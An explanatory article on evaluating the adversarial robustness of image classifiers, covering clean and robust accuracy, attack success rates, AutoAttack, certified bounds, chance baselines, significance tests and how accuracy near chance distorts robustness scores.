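# Chance baselines and accuracy cutoffs in judging the adversarial robustness of classifiers

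## What a robustness test of a classifier measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship" for a picture, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Its adversarial robustness is how well its answers stay correct when someone alters the inputs to make it err. Researchers estimate this by attacking the classifier on a set of labelled test inputs and counting how many it still labels correctly. That count is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how accurate the classifier was before the attack, and because a classifier that ignores its inputs can still get some answers right.

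Most of the research uses images, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. A neural network turns that list into ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

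*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a machine learning system to make an error. A malware author, for example, might rewrite a program until a detector classifies it as harmless. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Random testing is a poor way to find these weaknesses, which an attacker looks for directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

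Every test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want the classifier to output any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, because a defender cannot count on keeping a design secret. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input.

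*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, fixes the budget for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this budget equals eight steps on the original scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, but the limit applies to each value separately. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest single change. Another common choice is to limit the ℓ2 norm, the overall length of the change.

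The budget is small so that the original label stays correct after the attack. An altered picture of a frog, for example, should still be a picture of a frog. Real attackers don't have this limit, and a malware author can change as much of a file as he likes provided that it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although withstanding small changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand more realistic ones.

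### The scores and how they fit together

Suppose a test set has N inputs, the classifier labels C of them correctly, and R of those C stay correct under the attack. Four common scores are ratios of these counts. The last column gives their values for a test with 1,000 images, of which the classifier labels 900 correctly before the attack and 450 after it.

| Score | What it measures | Formula | Example |
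|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly | C / N | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | Share of all test inputs that are correct and stay so under the attack | R / N | 45% |
| Attack success rate | Share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors | (C − R) / C | 50% |
| Conditional robustness | Share of initially correct inputs that withstand the attack | R / C | 50% |

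Conditional robustness is one minus the attack success rate. Multiplying it by clean accuracy cancels the C and leaves robust accuracy:

R / N = (C / N) × (R / C), or robust accuracy = clean accuracy × conditional robustness.

In the example, 45% = 90% × 50%. The identity is exact because an input that the classifier gets wrong before the attack also counts as wrong after it. The attacker is allowed to leave the picture unchanged, so he succeeds whenever the classifier is already wrong. For the same reason, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

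Because the scores have different denominators, one model can do better than another on one score but not on the other. Suppose a second classifier gets only 500 of the 1,000 images right, and 450 of these survive the attack. Its robust accuracy is 45%, the same as the first classifier's, but the attack success rate is 10% instead of 50%. A paper that reports only attack success rates would make the second model look far more robust, though it withstands the attack on the same number of images as the first and misclassifies 400 more without an attack.

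Published work on defences normally reports both clean and robust accuracy, as Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench*, a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are defended. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in that study average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. A model with those two averages would have a conditional robustness of about 61% (53.44/87.49).

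### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The R in the table is the number of correct answers that one particular attack failed to overturn. True robust accuracy is stricter because it counts only the inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means no known method solves it efficiently as the network grows.

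The standard way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at the picture or at a random point close to it and calculates which direction of change in each colour value would raise the network's loss, a number that grows as the network gives more probability to the wrong classes. The attacker then moves each value a small step in that direction, brings any value that has gone outside the budget back within it, and repeats. If the search finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If it doesn't, a better search still might, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

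A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model for which the scale of its raw scores made the calculated gradient zero for almost every colour value, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not change the model's answers, but it made the attack work and produced a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

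Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses repeated queries to the model instead of gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

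AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Researchers still rely on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and uses it on 1,024 images per model.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known, and also lists their clean accuracy. It accepts only models that meet certain technical conditions. The top entry on its CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The bottom entry, an undefended model, has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy.

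Most of the models in between owe their robustness to adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the picture, and L for the loss. At each training step, PGD searches for the change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

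The leaderboard also shows that such figures are provisional. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 model under their own strongest attack, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. The small difference suggests that the original test was good. The entry in second place lost the lead when its figure fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Near the bottom, another model went from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers restarted one of the attacks 30 times instead of once. Failures this large seem to be rare among the leading models, but smaller overestimates are common. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) ran an automatically assembled set of attacks on 45 leading defences from the leaderboard and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of them.

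### Certificates and the lower bound

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer for a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains certificates by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the class that the network picks most often. When that class wins by a larger margin, a larger change to the input provably cannot overturn the result. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of the paper's classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% against changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5.

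Most practical certification methods may fail to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and often a loose one for networks that were not designed for certification.

One RobustBench entry, the model in 92nd place, shows both bounds. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two values, which are 0.4 percentage points apart, and this kind of testing can't get much more precise than that. The model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, so it mislabels more than half of unperturbed images. Yet its conditional robustness, 32.64 divided by 44.73, is 73%, close to the top entry's 79%.

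### Same answer or right answer

The limiting case is the constant classifier, which returns the same label, say "cat", for every input. No attack can change its answer, because the answer does not depend on the input, but the classifier is useless.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Beyond Robustness* to distinguish two easily confused properties. A classifier is *stable* on an input if it gives every permitted alteration of that input the same label as the original. It is *robust* on an input if it is stable there and the label is correct. The constant classifier is stable on all inputs, but robust only on those that belong to the class it always predicts. Calzavara and colleagues consider robustness the property that matters for a system under attack, because a classifier can be stable without being any good.

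Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, call a classifier "strong-robust" if, with high probability, it gives the same label to any two inputs that a reference judge, such as a human annotator, finds close together and labels alike. The definition doesn't require the classifier's label to match the judge's. Their theory implies that a classifier that misses some of the features it needs, but uses no unnecessary ones, is strong-robust even though it cannot be accurate. They give the constant function f(x) = 1 as a trivial strong-robust model, call it useless, and conclude that a classifier should be both strong-robust and accurate.

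"Robust" means stable in some papers and both stable and correct in others. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), for instance, calls a classifier "adversarially robust" if its answer stays the same, and "robustly correct" if its answer stays the same and is right.

The definition of an adversarial example has the same ambiguity. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give three versions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. An altered input can count as adversarial because the classifier's answer has changed, because the answer doesn't match the altered input's true label, or because it doesn't match the original input's true label. They add that the three definitions nearly coincide in practice, where classifiers are highly accurate and small changes don't affect the true label.

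That reassurance depends on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that always answers "cat" has no adversarial examples under the first version. Under the other two, every picture of something other than a cat is an adversarial example even before the attacker changes it.

In the table's test, which has 1,000 pictures spread evenly over ten classes, a constant classifier that always outputs "cat" labels 100 pictures correctly, and all 100 stay correct under attack. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%, its conditional robustness is 100% and its attack success rate is zero. The undefended network on RobustBench labels almost 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0%, so its attack success rate is 100%. It does worse than the constant classifier on every score in the table except clean accuracy.

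## What a classifier scores without looking at the input

On a test set with ten equally common classes, random guessing scores 10% on average, and always answering "cat" also scores 10%. The two can score very differently when some classes are more common than others, and under attack they differ even when the classes are balanced.

### The chance baseline

Suppose class c makes up a share π_c of the test set. A classifier that ignores its input can only pick each label with some fixed probability q_c. Its answer is then independent of the true label, and its expected accuracy is

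expected accuracy = π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + … + π_K q_K.

The q's add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the class shares. With K balanced classes, every share is 1/K, so the average is 1/K whatever the q's are. With ten classes, always answering "cat", rolling a ten-sided die and tossing a coin between "frog" and "truck" all have an expected accuracy of 10%. The chance baseline is 50% for two balanced classes, 10% for ten, 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000.

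When the classes are unequal in size, the expected accuracy of a classifier that ignores the input depends on how often it guesses each class. This accuracy is an average of the class shares, weighted by the guess frequencies, so it cannot exceed the largest share. The best strategy is therefore to name the most common class every time, and the chance baseline is that class's share. On a test set of 900 cats and 100 ships, always answering "cat" scores 90%, tossing a coin scores 50% on average, and randomly guessing "cat" nine times out of ten scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on average.

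Papers differ on which of these figures they call chance. *scMEDAL for the interpretable analysis of single-cell transcriptomics data* (2024), which predicts labels such as cell type from gene activity, uses the score from guessing classes in proportion to their shares and calls this more realistic than treating the classes as equally common. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a study of brain recordings from patients with spinal cord injury, uses the share of the largest class. A model that scores 85% on the cats and ships would beat the first baseline but not the second. The largest share is the safer choice because it is the highest expected score a classifier can get without looking at the input.

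The chance baseline depends on how many answers the test allows, which can be fewer than the model's labels. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers, which have 1,000 labels, but recorded only which of two candidate labels the model scored higher. Chance accuracy in that test is therefore 50%, rather than the 0.1% for guessing among all 1,000 labels.

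### Constant answers and random guesses under attack

No attack can lower the constant classifier's 10%, so its attack success rate is 0%.

A classifier that draws a new random label for each query gets about 100 of 1,000 pictures right at first, if the pictures are from ten balanced classes. An attacker can exploit this without gradients by repeating the queries. When the attacker resubmits those 100 pictures, altered or not, the classifier gets only about ten right, so the attack success rate is about 90% and robust accuracy is about 1%. A second attempt leaves about one picture that the classifier has labeled correctly every time. If the classifier must be right on all T queries, including the one with the unaltered picture, its expected accuracy is (1/10)^T.

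If a randomised classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it is right on all of N independent tries with probability p^N, which falls as N grows unless p is 0 or 1. An attacker can therefore raise the chance of an error by submitting the same picture repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until they get it. Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time on a given picture has only a 37% chance of being right 100 times in a row. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the picture.

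Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated tries affect randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of their classifications. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, split the results into batches, and counted each batch's vote as one prediction. As the number of tries grew, the randomised classifier became less accurate than a version that reused the same noise for every prediction. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original method.

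The deterministic version resets the random number generator before each prediction. The same reset would turn a pure guesser into a constant classifier, because it would draw the same label for every picture. Its robust accuracy would rise from nearly zero to 10%, although it would still ignore the picture.

The way a tester scores a randomised classifier can hide the difference between the guesser and the constant classifier. If he runs an attack and then scores one fresh answer per altered picture, both get 10%, however long the attack took. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, average accuracy over 200 runs, which estimates p rather than p^N. That is a fair measure against an attacker who gets one attempt, but not against one who can keep trying.

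Sharad and colleagues' defence adds a random number to each colour value before the picture reaches the network. As they increased the noise, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell towards 10%, which they describe as "akin to guessing". A score of 10% could mean that the network labels noisy pictures at random or that it gives nearly all of them the same label, and only random labelling would break down under repeated tries.

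### Scores below chance

With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier still scores 10% under attack, but a model that uses the input can score much lower. Chance accuracy comes from answers that are independent of the true labels, and an attack makes the model's answers depend on those labels. The attacker knows the right class for each picture and searches for a change that makes the model rank any of the nine wrong classes above it. If the attacker succeeds on every picture, accuracy is 0%.

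Sharad and colleagues ran 11 attacks against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.84%, using 100 altered pictures per attack. The network got none of the 100 right under eight of the attacks, and its average accuracy over all 11 was 2.27%. The probability that someone guessing among ten classes would miss all 100 pictures is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. An undefended ImageNet network in the same tests also scored 0% under several attacks, but someone guessing among 1,000 classes would probably get none of 100 pictures right either, so that figure is not evidence of a score below chance.

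A classifier can score far below chance only if it responds to its input. In a two-class task without an attacker, a model with 30% accuracy is useful, because reversing all its answers gives 70%. Reversal does not defend against an attack, because the attacker can target the reversed classifier. However, a defender can always fall back on giving the same answer to every input. A defence therefore has to beat chance to be worth having, but it is not guaranteed to reach even that score.

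### Testing whether an accuracy beats chance

A guesser seldom gets exactly 100 out of 1,000 pictures right. To judge whether a model has done better than luck, one calculates how often guessing would do at least as well. If each of n answers is right with probability p₀, independently of the others, the probability of k or more correct answers is

P(X ≥ k) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × p₀^j × (1 − p₀)^(n − j),

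where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. This is the one-sided exact binomial test. By convention, a score is statistically above chance if this probability, the p-value, is at most 5%.

For large n, a bell curve approximates the binomial distribution, and the limit that a guesser stays below about 95% of the time is

limit ≈ p₀ + 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

With a 10% baseline and 1,000 test inputs, the square root is 0.0095 and the limit is about 11.6%. With 10,000 inputs, the limit falls to about 10.5%. With a 50% baseline and 100 inputs, it is about 58%. The table gives limits from the exact test for balanced classes. A model's accuracy must exceed the limit to be significant, so in a two-class task with 100 inputs, the model needs at least 59 correct answers.

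| Classes | Chance baseline | Limit, 100 inputs | Limit, 1,000 inputs | Limit, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Researchers who classify brain recordings routinely use such limits because they have few trials. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* gives limits of 56%, 58% and 61% for 200 two-class trials at significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of speech decoding, sets the limits at 58.75% for 80 two-class trials and 24.5% for 200 five-class trials.

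The bell-curve approximation becomes unreliable with very few inputs. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) tests software that picks the correct fit between a drug molecule and a protein, with ten test cases and a chance baseline of about 7.7%. It uses the exact test because the sample is small and the baseline is far from 50%. Three correct picks out of ten would have an exact p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff. The bell curve without any correction gives 0.004, which understates the probability of doing at least this well by chance by a factor of about nine.

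Both versions of the test assume that the answers are independent. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. Each of the four models was in the pair for 504 pictures, and ten people judged each picture, which makes 5,040 judgements per model. People chose the label from one model, a ResNet-101, in 51.3% of its judgements. If the answers were independent, this would be significant under a binomial test, where the limit is 51.2%. But people who look at the same picture tend to give the same answer. Reznik and colleagues allowed for this by resampling both people and pictures, and got a 95% confidence interval of 47.3% to 55.3%, which includes chance.

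Repeated runs on the same data don't increase the sample size. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, which identifies which of three vowels a person heard, requires 115 correct answers out of 300 and warns that repeated splits of the same trials are not additional observations. Likewise, running an attack five times on 1,000 pictures doesn't produce 5,000 test inputs.

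Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. If 14 useless classifiers each have a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* made 14 comparisons, so it divided its 5% significance level by 14. This raised the requirement from 167 to 175 correct answers out of 300.

The spread of the scores can also help distinguish guessing from a constant answer. On a test set with exactly equal classes, a constant classifier always scores 1/K, while a guesser's scores vary. Both patterns appear in the vowel study. When the researchers disturbed the timing of the recordings, accuracy averaged 33.2% but ranged from 26.5% to 39.8% across the 20 participants. Another version of the system scored 33.3% for every participant. The researchers call that result degenerate, and it is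 what one would expect if the classifier always named the same vowel.

A model that passes the test probably uses its input, but it may still not be useful. With 10,000 test inputs, a ten-class model with 10.6% accuracy is significantly above chance but misclassifies almost nine inputs out of ten. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (2014) makes this point about neuroscience, where a true accuracy of 51% in a two-class task can be significant with enough data. The paper argues that accuracy must be considerably above chance to support the usual conclusions.

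It is easier to judge how far a score is above chance when there is also an estimate of the highest achievable score. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, all significantly above 50%. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.9% accuracy, so even the best model was well below what the task allowed.

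### Correcting an accuracy for chance

Sixty per cent is a poor score in a two-class task and a much better one in a ten-class task. Chance-corrected accuracy puts both on one scale by subtracting the baseline and dividing by the room for improvement:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance baseline) / (1 − chance baseline).

Chance-corrected accuracy, (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. An accuracy of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.20 with two balanced classes and (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.56 with ten. A ten-class model with 30% accuracy gets 0.22, slightly more than the two-class model with 60%.

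*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) explains the correction with a multiple-choice exam, and *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020) notes that examiners use basically the same formula to remove the effect of guessing. If a student knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate c, the score is a = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (a − c)/(1 − c). On this reading, a classifier with 60% accuracy in a two-class task recognizes 20% of the pictures and guesses at random on the other 80%.

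Real classifiers don't divide their inputs that way. Six of CIFAR-10's classes are animals and four are vehicles. A model that always told animals from vehicles but guessed within each group would score 20%, or 0.11 after correction, without knowing the exact class of any picture. The corrected score is a convenient scale, but it equals the share of known answers only if the model behaves like the student.

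Cohen's kappa has the same form as chance-corrected accuracy, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the accuracy, and p_e is the accuracy expected if the classifier gave each label as often as it does but ignored the input. To calculate p_e, multiply each class's share of the true labels by its share of the classifier's answers and add up the products. With K balanced classes, this sum is 1/K, so kappa and chance-corrected accuracy are identical. With unequal classes they can differ widely, because p_e, unlike the chance baseline, depends on the classifier's answers.

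Balanced accuracy is the average, over classes, of the share of each class that the classifier gets right. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that any classifier that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/K for K classes, whatever the class shares. He illustrates this with a fair bookmaker who takes one coin per answer and pays more for rare classes. In the test with 900 cats and 100 ships, a correct "cat" pays 1000/900 coins, so someone who always bets on "cat" spends 1,000 coins and wins back 1,000. Someone who bets on a classifier's answers makes money only if its balanced accuracy exceeds 1/K. In the software library scikit-learn, the function *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* has an option that rescales the result so that random performance scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

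The next table compares the constant classifier on the cats and ships with a model that gets 820 of the cats and 80 of the ships right. Both have an accuracy of 90%.

| Score | Always "cat" | 820 cats and 80 ships right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, rescaled | 0 | 0.71 |

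Chance-corrected accuracy is misleading here, since the second model recognises four ships out of five and gets the same zero as a model that recognises none. When classes are unequal, one of the other scores should accompany it, though those have weaknesses too. With only 100 ships in the test set, ten more mistakes on ships lower balanced accuracy by five percentage points, compared with about half a point for ten more mistakes on cats. Readers also can't work out one score from another. *ZeroMAG* (2026), which reports balanced accuracy for models of brain recordings, does not derive kappa from it because kappa also depends on how the errors are distributed.

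There is no agreed way to model chance. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) argues that lucky guesses depend on the algorithm, so an exact correction would need a separate model of chance for each classifier, which seems difficult or even impossible. It adds that a correction based only on the true class shares can't change a ranking, because every classifier on the same test set gets the same adjustment. This correction is therefore no use for ranking models on CIFAR-10, though it helps when comparing results across tasks with different numbers of classes.

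Verbal labels for the corrected values are also a poor guide to usefulness. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) reports a scale on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, but calls such interpretations somewhat arbitrary. It also cites another scale, on which any kappa below 0.60 shows significant disagreement. The ten-class model with 60% accuracy has a kappa of 0.56, which is moderate agreement on the first scale and significant disagreement on the second.

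The correction also enlarges random error because it divides by one minus the baseline. A classifier that guesses between two classes and reaches the 58% limit on 100 inputs gets a corrected score of 0.16 by luck.

For robust accuracy, the scale has a further defect, because its lowest possible score depends on the number of classes. With K balanced classes, that score is −1/(K − 1). A model that fails on every attacked picture therefore gets −1 with two classes, (0 − 0.1)/0.9 = −0.11 with ten, and −0.001 with 1,000, which looks almost the same as chance. On clean inputs, a constant classifier and one that guesses at random both score zero. Under attack, the constant classifier still scores zero, but one that makes a new random guess on each query falls below zero once the attacker queries it twice.

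## How accuracy near chance distorts robustness scores

When a classifier's clean accuracy falls towards the chance baseline, some robustness scores improve, some shrink because there is little accuracy left to lose, and some become too noisy to use. The example classifier labels 900 of 1,000 ten-class pictures correctly without an attack and 450 under attack. Suppose its owner picks a share s of the pictures at random and answers "cat" on those, whatever the network's output. The attacker can't influence which pictures the owner picks.

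The answer "cat" is right for a tenth of the picked pictures, and no attack can change it. The two accuracies are therefore

clean accuracy = 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s,

robust accuracy = 0.45(1 − s) + 0.1s.

| Share answered "cat" | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional robustness | Attack success rate | Drop in accuracy | Correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 45 points | 900 |
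| 50% | 50% | 27.5% | 55% | 45% | 22.5 points | 500 |
| 90% | 18% | 13.5% | 75% | 25% | 4.5 points | 180 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0 points | 100 |

Conditional robustness doubles, and the attack success rate and the drop in accuracy both fall to zero, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

### Attack success rate and conditional robustness

Conditional robustness rises because no attack can overturn the constant answers, and they make up a growing share of the correct ones. When the owner answers "cat" on 90% of the pictures, these constant answers account for 90 of the 180 correct answers.

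A classifier can also look fragile as its accuracy falls to chance. Suppose the owner gives a new random label on each query instead of "cat". An attacker can then resubmit the picture until the label is wrong. With s at 90%, clean accuracy is still 18% on average, but robust accuracy is only about 4.5%, and conditional robustness is 25%, compared with 75% with "cat". The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the filler answers.

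Both scores also become noisier, because their denominator is the number of correct inputs. If a classifier gets C inputs right and a share p of them withstand the attack, the 95% margin of error for p is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/C).

With p at 50%, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for 900 correctly classified inputs and 9.8 points for 100. On a balanced test with 100 classes and 1,000 pictures, a model at chance classifies only about ten pictures correctly, so the margin is 31 points. Robust accuracy doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is the whole test set. A robust accuracy of 5% on 1,000 pictures has a margin of about 1.4 points.

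### Drop in accuracy, natural error and boundary error

The drop in accuracy is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, or (C − R)/N in terms of the counts. It can't exceed clean accuracy, so a ten-class model at chance can lose at most 10 percentage points. A model that goes from 90% to 60% loses 30 points, while one that goes from 10% to 0% loses only 10, even though the attack overturned a third of the first model's correct answers and all of the second model's.

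The same quantity appears in the theory of robust training under another name. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the training method TRADES in 2019, split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, or 1 − C/N. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary, the surface in input space where its answer changes. If the attack finds every error possible within the budget, the drop in accuracy equals boundary error. If the attack misses some, the drop is smaller than boundary error.

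The example classifier has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 45%, which add up to a robust error of 55%. The undefended network on RobustBench has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%. A constant classifier gives every input the same answer, so it has no decision boundary and its boundary error is zero. On ten balanced classes, its robust error of 90% is all natural error.

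TRADES uses the split in its training loss, which for a picture x with label y is

L(θ, x, y) + β × max over permitted δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) denotes the class probabilities that the network outputs, D measures how much they differ between the original and the altered picture, and β is the weight of the second term. The second term does not contain the correct label, and it is zero for a network that outputs the same probabilities for every picture. Only the first term therefore penalizes such a network.

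The split shows both kinds of failure without dividing by clean accuracy. Boundary error alone would be as misleading as the drop in accuracy.

### Distance to the nearest error

Some testers measure the smallest change that causes an error on each input, instead of fixing a budget and counting the inputs that the classifier still gets right. The average distance then depends on how they handle two groups of inputs. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have a distance of zero. If the tester includes them, the average falls as clean accuracy falls, and excluding them gives another conditional score. Inputs on which the attack never succeeds have no measured distance, so the tester has to assign them a maximum or leave them out.

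Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attack models that include reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies. In one type of attack, they edit a reply that people rejected and count the steps until it outscores the preferred reply. If it hasn't done so within 512 steps, they record the maximum, 512. A reward model that gave every text the same score would never fail by this criterion, so it would get the best possible average, 512. Testing how well it ranks unedited replies would reveal the flaw, and Tamber and colleagues also measure how well their models do their ordinary task.

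The distance to the nearest error also depends on how an error is defined. For a classifier that always answers "cat", the distance is infinite if an error means a changed answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also list a definition in which an error is an answer that doesn't match what the altered picture now shows. Under that definition, the distance from a cat picture is finite, because a large enough change turns the cat into something else.

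An earlier benchmark tried to remove the influence of clean accuracy altogether. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, noticed that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the allowed distortion D grows:

η(D) = η(0) × e^(−λD).

Here η(0) is clean accuracy, λ is the rate of decline, and D is the root mean square change per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by one step therefore gives a distortion of 1. The half-distortion, ln 2/λ, is the value of D at which accuracy has fallen to half of η(0).

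Clean accuracy cancels out of the half-distortion, but scores near chance are still distorted. The half-distortion is the budget D at which conditional robustness, η(D)/η(0), reaches 50%. A constant classifier's accuracy never halves, so its half-distortion is infinite. In the owner-and-cats construction, the half-distortion is infinite once the owner answers "cat" on more than 90% of the pictures, because more than half of the correct answers then cannot be overturned.

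Maho and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The least accurate was AlexNet, an old network with a clean accuracy of 56.8%. Its half-distortion against an attacker with full access to the model was 0.19, higher than that of 12 of the other 15 models, all of which had clean accuracies of at least 74.9%. Its half-distortion against an attacker who sees only the predicted label was 2.17, the lowest of the 16.

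AlexNet's good result might come from selection, but it can't come from lucky guesses, since the chance baseline on ImageNet is 0.1%. Each model's half-distortion depends on the pictures it gets right, and a less accurate model probably gets mostly easy ones right. Comparing the models only on pictures that all of them label correctly would remove that difference. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee a high half-distortion, nor does it mean that a high one isn't real. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.8%, only slightly above AlexNet's, but its half-distortion under the full-access attack was 2.56, more than 13 times as high as AlexNet's.

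### Robust accuracy

Answering "cat" more often lowered robust accuracy in the table only because the original classifier's 45% was above the 10% that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. Always answering "cat" would raise an undefended network's robust accuracy from 0% to 10%.

Near chance, the main weakness of robust accuracy is that it doesn't show why the classifier fails. A score of 10% could come from a constant classifier or from one with 95% clean accuracy that loses almost nine in ten of its correct answers to the attack. A paper that reports robust accuracy therefore needs to report clean accuracy too, so that readers can distinguish these cases.

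### The case for scoring only initially correct inputs

Another response to this ambiguity is to use a conditional score, such as an attack success rate calculated only on inputs that the model got right before the attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which studied whether larger language models are harder to attack. They argue that without this restriction, it would be unclear whether a mistake on an attacked input was due to a lack of robustness or a lack of capability. The concern is reasonable in a study of model size, because small models often make more mistakes even without an attack.

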